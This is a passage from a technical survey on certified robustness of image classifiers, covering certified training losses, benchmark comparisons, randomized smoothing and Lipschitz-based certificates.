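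SABR, which Müller and co-authors introduced, first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box around the point the attack finds. The small box has radius λε, for some λ between 0 and 1, and SABR moves its centre inwards if necessary to keep it inside the full box. The loss is the usual interval loss, computed on the small box alone. With λ = 1/3 in the example, the small box has radius 0.05 and centre (0.5, 0.4). The first unit lies between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5, so the bound on the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.64.

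That loss is still above the true worst case of 0.60, but only because the attack succeeded. If the attack had stalled at the original input, the small box would have given a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, which is too low because inputs outside the small box have a margin of 0.2.

TAPS instead divides the network into two parts. It bounds the first part's outputs with intervals, then uses an attack to search the resulting box for hidden values that minimize the second part's margin. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. The second part needs at least one ReLU layer for this to make any difference, because with only the final linear layer, the attack would find the same corner of the box that the interval bound already uses. TAPS also runs a separate attack for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there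 are many classes. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are simpler. Write m_att for the margin at the attack point, m_int for the interval bound on the margin, and ℓ for the loss as a function of the margin. The two losses are

MTL-IBP: (1 − λ) · ℓ(m_att) + λ · ℓ(m_int)

CC-IBP: ℓ( (1 − λ) · m_att + λ · m_int ).

MTL-IBP averages the losses, while CC-IBP averages the margins. In the example, with λ = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.671 and CC-IBP gives 0.668. Because ℓ is convex, the MTL-IBP loss is never the smaller of the two. The difference is much larger when the interval bound is very loose. With an attack margin of 2, an interval margin of −100 and λ = 0.01, CC-IBP gives 0.32 and MTL-IBP gives 1.13, of which the interval term contributes 1.00.

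De Palma and co-authors proposed a definition that covers several of these methods. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* restates it, a loss with a parameter λ is expressive if

- it equals the attack loss at λ = 0 and the loss from the sound bound at λ = 1,
- it lies between those two losses for every λ in between, and
- it is continuous in λ and increases with it.

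MTL-IBP and CC-IBP meet these conditions, and so does SABR, where λ sets the size of the box. TAPS can only move its split by whole layers, so it doesn't offer a continuous range. The definition is useful because it places all these methods on one scale between adversarial training and interval training. It doesn't require the loss to estimate the true worst case well at any particular setting.

IBP-R, an earlier method, adds a penalty to the ordinary adversarial loss instead of using such a setting. The penalty is based on the area of the regions that replace the ReLUs in a relaxation. For the triangle around an unstable ReLU with input bounds l and u, the area is u|l|/2, and it becomes zero once the neuron is stable. Over four training runs on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, IBP-R averaged 60.8% certified accuracy, compared with 63.5% for SABR and 63.2% for MTL-IBP.

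### Where the certificate comes from

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) put most of these methods into one code base and retrained them under the same conditions. Their standard network has seven layers and more than ten million weights. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they certified each trained network with intervals, with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound, and with MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

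| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 66.09% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

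Interval bounds prove almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network, although its training loss included an interval term. The complete verifier proves this network robust on 64.41% of the images, more than for any other network in the table. Attacks fail on 67.69% of the images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points. For the interval-trained network, the complete verifier adds less than two points to what interval bounds already prove.

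The interval term seems to help by leaving fewer unstable neurons for a branch-and-bound verifier to split on. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons from below by sampling inputs and from above with intervals. It was between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network, compared with 0.97% to 1.26% in the interval-trained one. Even a few unstable neurons can make an interval bound too loose to be useful, because the errors grow from layer to layer, but a verifier can still work through them. By contrast, MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images for any network with purely adversarial training, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

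Leaving the proof to a complete verifier takes a lot of computing. The MTL-IBP network took about 10 hours to train on one graphics processor and 75 hours to verify on the 10,000 test images. Relying on the verifier is also a drawback for anyone who wants a certificate for each new input while the system is running. An interval-trained network's outputs can often be certified with little computing, but the MTL-IBP network's almost never can. Certified accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts a ten-minute proof the same as a one-millisecond proof.

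### Lowering the weight on the interval term

Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise as λ falls from 1 towards 0. Certified accuracy also rises at first, but then drops sharply. Mao and colleagues found this pattern for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports the same pattern for its own method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using eight values of λ between 0.0005 and 0.05.

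Three of the tuned CIFAR-10 networks show the rough size of the effect at 2/255, although they differ in other settings too. Pure interval training gives 67.49% standard and 55.99% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, with a λ of only 0.01, gives 78.82% and 64.41%. Pure adversarial training gives 88.67% standard accuracy, and its certified accuracy appears to be near zero, judging from only ten test images. The most useful setting is therefore very close to adversarial training, but the 1% weight on the interval term lets a verifier certify the network on most test images.

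The best settings are quite different at 8/255, where Mao and colleagues settled on λ = 0.5 for MTL-IBP and a SABR box with 0.7 of the full radius, compared with 0.1 of the radius at 2/255. At 2/255 they also multiplied SABR's limits by 0.8 after every ReLU, another step that makes the loss unsound. The larger ball makes more neurons unstable, so training presumably has to favour stability more strongly before the verifier can handle the network.

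Mao, Balauca and Vechev also measured the ratio of exact to interval output width, introduced by Mao, Müller and colleagues, in networks trained with the newer methods. A higher ratio means tighter intervals. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy consistently fell as the ratio rose, and the best networks had ratios close to zero, which is strong evidence against tight intervals. The evidence is much weaker at the larger radii, where the relation was unclear and networks with similar ratios could have quite different certified accuracies.

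### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks still have the best standard accuracy and the best resistance to attacks. Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that performance through distillation, in which one network (the student) is trained to imitate another that has already been trained (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with fixed weights and the same architecture as the student.

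CC-DIST, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduced in February, compares the two networks at their features, the activations just before the last linear layer. Let t_i be the teacher's value for feature i on the unmodified image. For the student, CC-DIST mixes the feature's value at the attack point with its interval limits, using the same λ as in CC-IBP. This gives a lower value low_i and an upper value high_i. The method then adds to the CC-IBP loss a multiple of

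sum over i of max { (low_i − t_i)², (high_i − t_i)² }.

At λ = 0 this is the squared distance between the student's features under attack and the teacher's features. At λ = 1 it is an upper bound on the largest distance any input in the ball could cause.

The evidence for CC-DIST is better than usual, because it comes with six training runs per setting and 95% confidence intervals:

| Setting | Standard: CC-IBP | Standard: CC-DIST | Certified: CC-IBP | Certified: CC-DIST |
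|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% |

The teacher raised standard accuracy in every setting, and certified accuracy in all but CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the intervals overlap heavily. For comparison with the last row, Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 6.13% on the same task in 2018.

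AD-CERT, from June 2026, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. The teacher sees the unmodified image and the student sees the attacked one. The loss is

(1 − λ) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_att) + λ · (interval loss of the student),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* proves that, up to a constant, the first term is ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. This changes what the student aims for. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without end. With a teacher that gives 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by ln 8, about 2.1. The paper suggests that this finite target makes the loss smoother, but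 doesn't test that explanation directly.

The first term is no longer a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so AD-CERT falls outside the definition of an expressive loss. It departs slightly further from the theory than its predecessors did, apparently without harm.

The student has to train on attacked images for the distillation to work. In a test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without the interval term, a student trained to match its teacher only on unmodified images reached 81.32% standard accuracy but only 0.52% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. A student trained on attacked images instead reached 41.64% under attack.

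The June comparison gives the following results, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. Most figures for older methods come from the retuned networks of Mao, Balauca and Vechev. The TAPS row gives the results for either TAPS or STAPS, whichever had the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
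| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / **65.08%** | 53.69% / **35.84%** | 40.06% / **28.19%** |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in all three settings, though SortNet, which uses a different architecture, reaches 40.39% at 8/255. CC-DIST has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT in all three. The choice between them depends on the relative importance of certified and standard accuracy.

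AD-CERT's teachers are much more accurate on unmodified images, at 88.67%, 73.55% and 46.78% in the three settings, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher. Ten images is a very small sample, but the closely related teachers of CC-DIST were tested on 500 images each. Of those images, 1.2% were certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. So "almost no certifiable inputs" fairly describes adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, but probably not on TinyImageNet at this very small radius.

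AD-CERT's abstract reports a larger advantage over feature distillation, up to 5.40 points in a "unified setup". This figure comes from CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where AD-CERT certified 65.20% and a retrained CC-DIST certified 59.80%. But CC-DIST had certified 64.60% in its own paper. The unified setup used AD-CERT's teacher and tuned settings, and the AD-CERT paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap. The difference of about half a point in the table is therefore a better guide to AD-CERT's advantage.

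### Retuned baselines and random seeds

A half-point difference is so small that the way researchers run the comparison can decide which method wins. Mao and colleagues found that researchers usually copied the published numbers for competing methods, even though the training schedules and verifiers differed, and that they had tuned their settings too little. Several implementations also handled batch normalisation wrongly, for instance by changing its statistics more than once in a single training step. After Mao and colleagues fixed these faults and tuned every method, nearly all the methods beat their published results.

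Tuning considerably improved plain interval training, the oldest method. On MNIST at radius 0.3, its published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning. The best newer method had about 8% less error than interval training in the published figures, but only 2.5% less after all the methods were retuned.

Results on CIFAR-10 depend on the radius. At 8/255, Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds. The average certified accuracies of interval training, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP all fell between 34.89% and 35.32%, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.62 points, so there was no clear difference between them. MTL-IBP did have about five points more standard accuracy than interval training, so the newer losses are still worth using at this radius, but for a different reason from the one their papers emphasised.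 At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was clearly higher, at 64.00% compared with 55.32% for interval training, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.68 points.

The methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255. On 5,206 images, none of the networks was provably robust, and on 2,268, all six were. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 766 and 18. Some images seem to be hard for this kind of network whatever the loss, which may be why new losses have added so little at this radius.

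The choice of verifier matters less. MN-BaB and OVAL, another complete verifier, gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. This is a difference of at most 0.15 percentage points, but it isn't negligible next to AD-CERT's lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points over CC-DIST.

Le and Cao (2026) reach a much harsher conclusion in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in random seed, stopping each at 99.4% accuracy, and ran a complete verifier on the same 100 images for every network. At radius 0.007, the networks certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a task of recognising frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on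 certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest claimed improvement was 9.85 points, and they concluded that such results are probably unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far for the methods discussed here. Le and Cao trained their networks with the ordinary loss, which does nothing to make a network verifiable, so whether a verifier succeeds is largely a matter of luck. Their results also varied most at radii where certified accuracy was falling steeply. Certified training removes most of this luck. In the three-seed experiments of Mao and colleagues, the standard deviation of certified accuracy never exceeded 0.68 points on any dataset, so the choice of seed can't explain an eight-point improvement over interval training.

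An improvement of half a point can be due to random variation between runs. In single runs, AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 0.48 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 0.31 on TinyImageNet, while the standard deviations for MTL-IBP in those settings were 0.37 and 0.21. The evidence is better at 8/255, where the averages over three seeds were 35.78% for AD-CERT, 35.05% for MTL-IBP and 34.68% for CC-DIST, with standard deviations of 0.15, 0.90 and 0.32. AD-CERT's lead over CC-DIST looks real there, at least with the settings used, but its lead over MTL-IBP is less certain.

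Seed variance affects claims about training methods more than it affects certificates. If one of Le and Cao's lucky networks is provably robust on an image, the proof holds however the network came about, and an engineer may reasonably deploy it. But the engineer can't assume the network will do as well on new images. When Le and Cao split their 100 images into two halves, the correlation between networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.966 for MNIST but as low as 0.311 for the Mars pictures.

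## Certifying a classifier averaged over random noise

The methods described so far have to pass bounds through every layer, which limits the size of network they can handle. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes a vote. The vote is a classifier, and its robustness follows from how often the network gives each answer. The proof uses nothing else about the network, so it works for any size and architecture. In the survey by Li and colleagues, smoothing scales to full-resolution ImageNet, while deterministic methods scale only to TinyImageNet.

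Lécuyer and co-authors proved the first such guarantee, but their radius was smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius that can be proved from the votes alone. It also compared smoothing with a later version of Wong and Kolter's deterministic method on the same small network. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and its advantage grew with a larger network, which the deterministic method could not handle.

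### The certified radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns a class to an input. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + e) = c ),

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Suppose f gives class A with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g gives class A for every input closer to x than

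R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler radius also holds whenever p_A exceeds one half:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

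To see why the theorem holds, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. The noisy copies now centre on x + δ, but they overlap heavily with the copies around x, so the votes cannot change arbitrarily. The worst possible f gives class A to 99% of the noise around x and to as little as possible of the noise around x + δ. It must therefore place its 1% of other answers where the shift raises the probability most. The ratio between the two noise densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with another class on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other f loses more votes. With this boundary, class A's share after the shift is

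Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ| / σ ).

In the example, class A's share falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1.0 and to 50% at 1.16, where it can lose the vote.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify a larger radius, because the classifier with the flat boundary would violate any larger certificate. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose f classifies single numbers, returning B between −0.52 and 0.52 and A everywhere else. With σ = 1, class A gets about 60% of the votes at zero and more at every other point. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.25 at zero.

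The same example shows that smoothing can damage a classifier by eliminating a class, in this case class B. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies this effect for classes that occupy bounded regions or narrow cones. More noise first raises the certified radius R, which is proportional to σ, but it also shrinks the class's region until it vanishes.

### Estimating the votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

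1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and choose the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second round needs new copies because the candidate may have won the first by luck, and counting the same votes again would overestimate its share.

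At the same rate of agreement, a smaller sample gives a smaller radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of copies agreeing, 100,000 copies give a bound of about 0.989 and a radius of 1.145, close to the ideal 1.16, while 1,000 copies give a radius of about 0.99. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses the resulting loss in certified accuracy. At any one radius, this loss depends on how p_A varies across the dataset, so the paper derives an average over cut-off values of p_A between 0.5 and 1.

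The number of samples also caps the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A classifier that always gives the same answer is robust at every distance, but this procedure would certify it to no more than 3.8σ. Raising the limit to 5σ would take about 24 million samples.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so the 500 images in the main experiment took about 15 hours. At that speed, the standard validation set of 50,000 images would take two months. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per image with 100 noisy copies. These predictions were right on 65% of images, and the classifier abstained on 12%.

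Two newer papers try to reduce the amount of sampling or get more out of it. Smoothing estimates p_A from scratch for every input, so *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly. A single calibration step turns these predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Unlike the original procedure, such calibration normally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps p_A and p_B separate. If class A gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the two-class formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, whereas the standard procedure abstains. The paper finds that keeping the two probabilities separate matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out. Cohen and colleagues had used the simpler formula because, in their experiments, most of the remaining votes usually went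 to the runner-up.

A sampled certificate is weaker than a deterministic proof. First, it has a failure probability of 0.001 per input. This is negligible in a test on 500 images, but a system that issued a million certificates could issue up to about a thousand false ones. Second, the theorem describes the exact vote, while a deployed system uses a sampled one. Although the certificate protects against wrong answers, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain.

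### Training networks to classify noisy images

The theorem holds for any network, but the certificate is useful only if the network classifies noisy images well. Ordinary networks don't, because the noise is so large. A 224 × 224 × 3 ImageNet input has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 194, more than a hundred times the radius being certified. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply without training on noisy images, which makes it hard to add smoothing to an existing model.

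The simplest remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh noise to each training image and otherwise trains as usual. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined this with an attack on the smoothed classifier. They look for a nearby image x′ that maximises

−log( average over noise of F_y(x′ + e) ),

where F_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. They then train on noisy copies of x′.

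An earlier attack, which Cohen and colleagues tried without much success, averaged the logarithms instead. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, so Salman's loss is 0.80. Averaging the logarithms gives 3.51, nearly all of it from the copy the network already gets wrong. An attack can raise that loss by lowering the correct class's probability on a few copies that are already misclassified, which doesn't change the vote.

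During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the average from at most eight noisy copies of each input. That is enough for a training signal but far too few for a certificate, so they certified the finished network with the usual procedure. Attacking the base network alone, as in ordinary adversarial training, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

MACER (Zhai et al., 2020) trains without adversarial attacks. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) describes it as maximising the certified radius directly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, MACER certifies 34.0% of the images at radius 1.0, compared with 33.7% for Salman's method, which uses attacks, so they seem unnecessary in this setting.

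Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. Carlini and co-authors (2023) use a pretrained diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The theorem holds for any f, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together, and neither needs training for robustness. This method comes closest to certifying an off-the-shelf model, although each of the 100,000 noisy copies must pass through both networks.

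### Results on ImageNet

The early results of Cohen and Salman are directly comparable because both groups used a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network), 500 test images, the same certification procedure and a failure probability of 0.001. For each radius, the table gives each group's best result across the noise levels it tried.

| Euclidean radius | Gaussian augmentation (Cohen) | Attacks on the smoothed classifier (Salman) |
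|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| 3.5 | 9% | 17% |

Larger radii need more noise, which lowers standard accuracy. Cohen's best network at radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had a standard accuracy of 67%, while the best one at radius 2.0 used σ = 1.0 and had 44%. The main text lists σ = 0.5 for the second result, but this must be a mistake, since 3.8σ would then be only 1.9, below the radius of 2.0. The appendix correctly gives σ = 1.0.

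Newer training methods have added little on ImageNet. At radius 2.0 with σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy of 26.9% for Salman's method, 26.8% for CAT-RS (2023) and 27.0% for their own method. On 500 images, one standard error is about two percentage points, so these results are indistinguishable. The comparison doesn't include diffusion denoisers, so it doesn't measure the best accuracy that smoothing can reach.

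Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, also inject noise inside the network. They report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0, and claim to beat earlier certified defences. But Salman's method had already reached 56% and 28% at those radii in 2019.

Their ImageNet baseline also appears to be wrong. For plain smoothing with σ = 0.25, they list 48.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and zero at 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at 0.5. The σ = 0.5 row also lists Cohen's figures at half their original radii. This makes the improvement over plain smoothing look much larger than it is. Some of the other smoothing methods in the table have nonzero accuracy at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25, but the standard procedure with 100,000 samples can't certify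 a radius above 0.95 at that noise level. Their figures must come from a different procedure or scale, so they can't be ranked against Cohen's or Salman's.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) claim state-of-the-art or competitive certified accuracy on ImageNet with little computation. Their certificate uses a formula based on the shape of each class in a pretrained network's features, and requires a limit on how fast those features can change.

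### High dimensions and the largest-change norm

The training methods in the previous two sections certify against changes limited in size at each pixel, while smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies against changes limited in Euclidean distance. If each of d pixel values may change by up to ε, the Euclidean distance can reach ε√d. A certified Euclidean radius of R therefore guarantees a per-pixel radius of only R/√d.

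For Gaussian noise, the vote shares alone don't allow a better conversion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the changes certifiable from those shares form exactly a Euclidean ball, and the largest cube that fits inside a ball of radius R has half-width R/√d. This argument doesn't cover other kinds of noise, which they suspected might suit other norms.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55. A maximum change of 2/255 per pixel value therefore corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 0.435, which smoothing can handle well. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of the images at that radius, with 86.2% standard accuracy. AD-CERT, the ReLU network with the highest certified accuracy in the previous section's comparison, reached 65.08% certified accuracy and 79.21% standard accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because Salman and colleagues chose the best of all their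 models, including some trained with extra images, and their certificates hold only with high probability.

At 8/255, the required Euclidean radius rises to 1.74 and the order reverses. Salman's best CIFAR-10 models certify about 25% of images at that radius, while AD-CERT certifies 35.84% at 8/255. ImageNet is harder still, because √d is about 388. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 samples, the certified Euclidean radius cannot exceed 3.8 even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, which allows a change of at most 2.5/255 per pixel value.

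Higher resolution also allows more noise, because averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. If a smoothed classifier works on small images with noise σ, averaging first gives a classifier for images with twice the width and height that tolerates noise 2σ and has twice the Euclidean radius. Since √d also doubles, the largest-change radius stays the same, so higher resolution by itself neither helps nor hurts against a fixed change per pixel.

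The argument works because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Without that redundancy, the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension grows, even for Euclidean distance. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* shows this for a class confined to a bounded region. Typical noise has length σ√d, so σ must fall as d grows to keep most noisy copies inside the region.

### The dispute over average certified radius

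Many papers on smoothing summarise a network by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean of R over the test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that proposed a customised model and claimed the best results. Seven of the ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Their main objection is that ACR rewards very high confidence on easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. An increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing.

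A useless classifier can therefore get an excellent score. Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, while the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 100 samples per image, the useful classifier has a slightly higher ACR, 0.756 compared with 0.750. With 200 samples, its ACR is slightly lower, 0.909 compared with 0.913. With 100,000 samples, the constant classifier scores about 1.9, while the useful one can never exceed 1.28.

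Real training methods show a milder version of the same bias. Sun and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 include the following, where certified accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Salman's attacks | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
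| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun's method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The methods with higher ACR are more accurate at large radii but classify fewer images correctly at radius 0. Sun and colleagues built a method to exploit this, which discards images with low p_A during training, samples easy images more often, and searches for noise of the same length that fools the network. It achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested. On ImageNet, it reproduced between 85% and 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over Gaussian augmentation.

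Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using average certified radius (ACR) and recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, as Carlini and co-authors had already done. Much of the apparent progress remains on this measure. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, CAT-RS has higher certified accuracy than Gaussian augmentation at every positive radius they list, for example 58.8% compared with 50.0% at radius 0.5, and 38.5% compared with 23.8% at 1.0. It is less accurate only at radius 0, with 76.3% compared with 81.3%. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made progress.

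However, their proposed measure doesn't remove the incentive to neglect hard images. Their own method, which discards them, beats CAT-RS at every listed radius on this measure too. Discarding hard images may also do less harm than their argument suggests. At σ = 0.25, doing so without the other two changes lowered standard accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the search for adversarial noise lowered it by 4.6 points.

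Sun and colleagues also suggest publishing the full distribution of p_A, which would let readers compare networks under different sample sizes. One network is clearly better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it has more images with p_A above that threshold. Gaussian augmentation and CAT-RS can't be ranked this way, because Gaussian augmentation has more images above 0.5 and CAT-RS has more near 1. The choice between them depends on how large a perturbation the classifier has to withstand.

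## Limiting how fast a network's output can change

If a network's output provably cannot change faster than a known rate, certifying an input takes a single run of the network, compared with about 100,000 for randomized smoothing. The gap between the top class's score and the others, combined with the rate, gives the shortest distance the input would have to move for another class to catch up. Because the rate holds everywhere, this works for any input, including those not used in training. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that the check takes milliseconds per input, but that rounding errors in the network's arithmetic can produce false certificates.

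If we know a limit on how fast the network's output can change, we can also prove the two-run property from the first section, that nearby inputs get nearby scores, for every pair of inputs at once.

### The certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs. Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. A function with a constant of at most 1, called 1-Lipschitz, never moves two points further apart. Finding K exactly is NP-hard for a neural network, but a certificate needs only an upper bound L.

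Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive the radius from the margin, which is the top logit minus the runner-up. If the input moves a distance r, the list of logits moves at most Lr. Suppose the top logit falls by a and the runner-up rises by b. Then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², and the total loss of margin, a + b, is largest when a and b are equal. It can therefore never exceed √2 · Lr, so the class stays the same for every r below

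R = margin / (√2 · L).

With logits of 1.0 and 0.4 and a constant of 1, the margin is 0.6 and the radius is about 0.42. At that distance, the top logit can fall by 0.3 while the other rises by 0.3, leaving both at 0.7. Most papers on these networks report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with the same constant.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that is often tighter. If w_A and w_B are the last layer's weights for two classes, the margin between the classes changes at most |w_A − w_B| times as fast as the last hidden layer does. For weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), this factor is 0.63. The general formula gives 1.90 because it doesn't account for similar weights making the two logits rise and fall together.

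### Why the product of layer norms is loose

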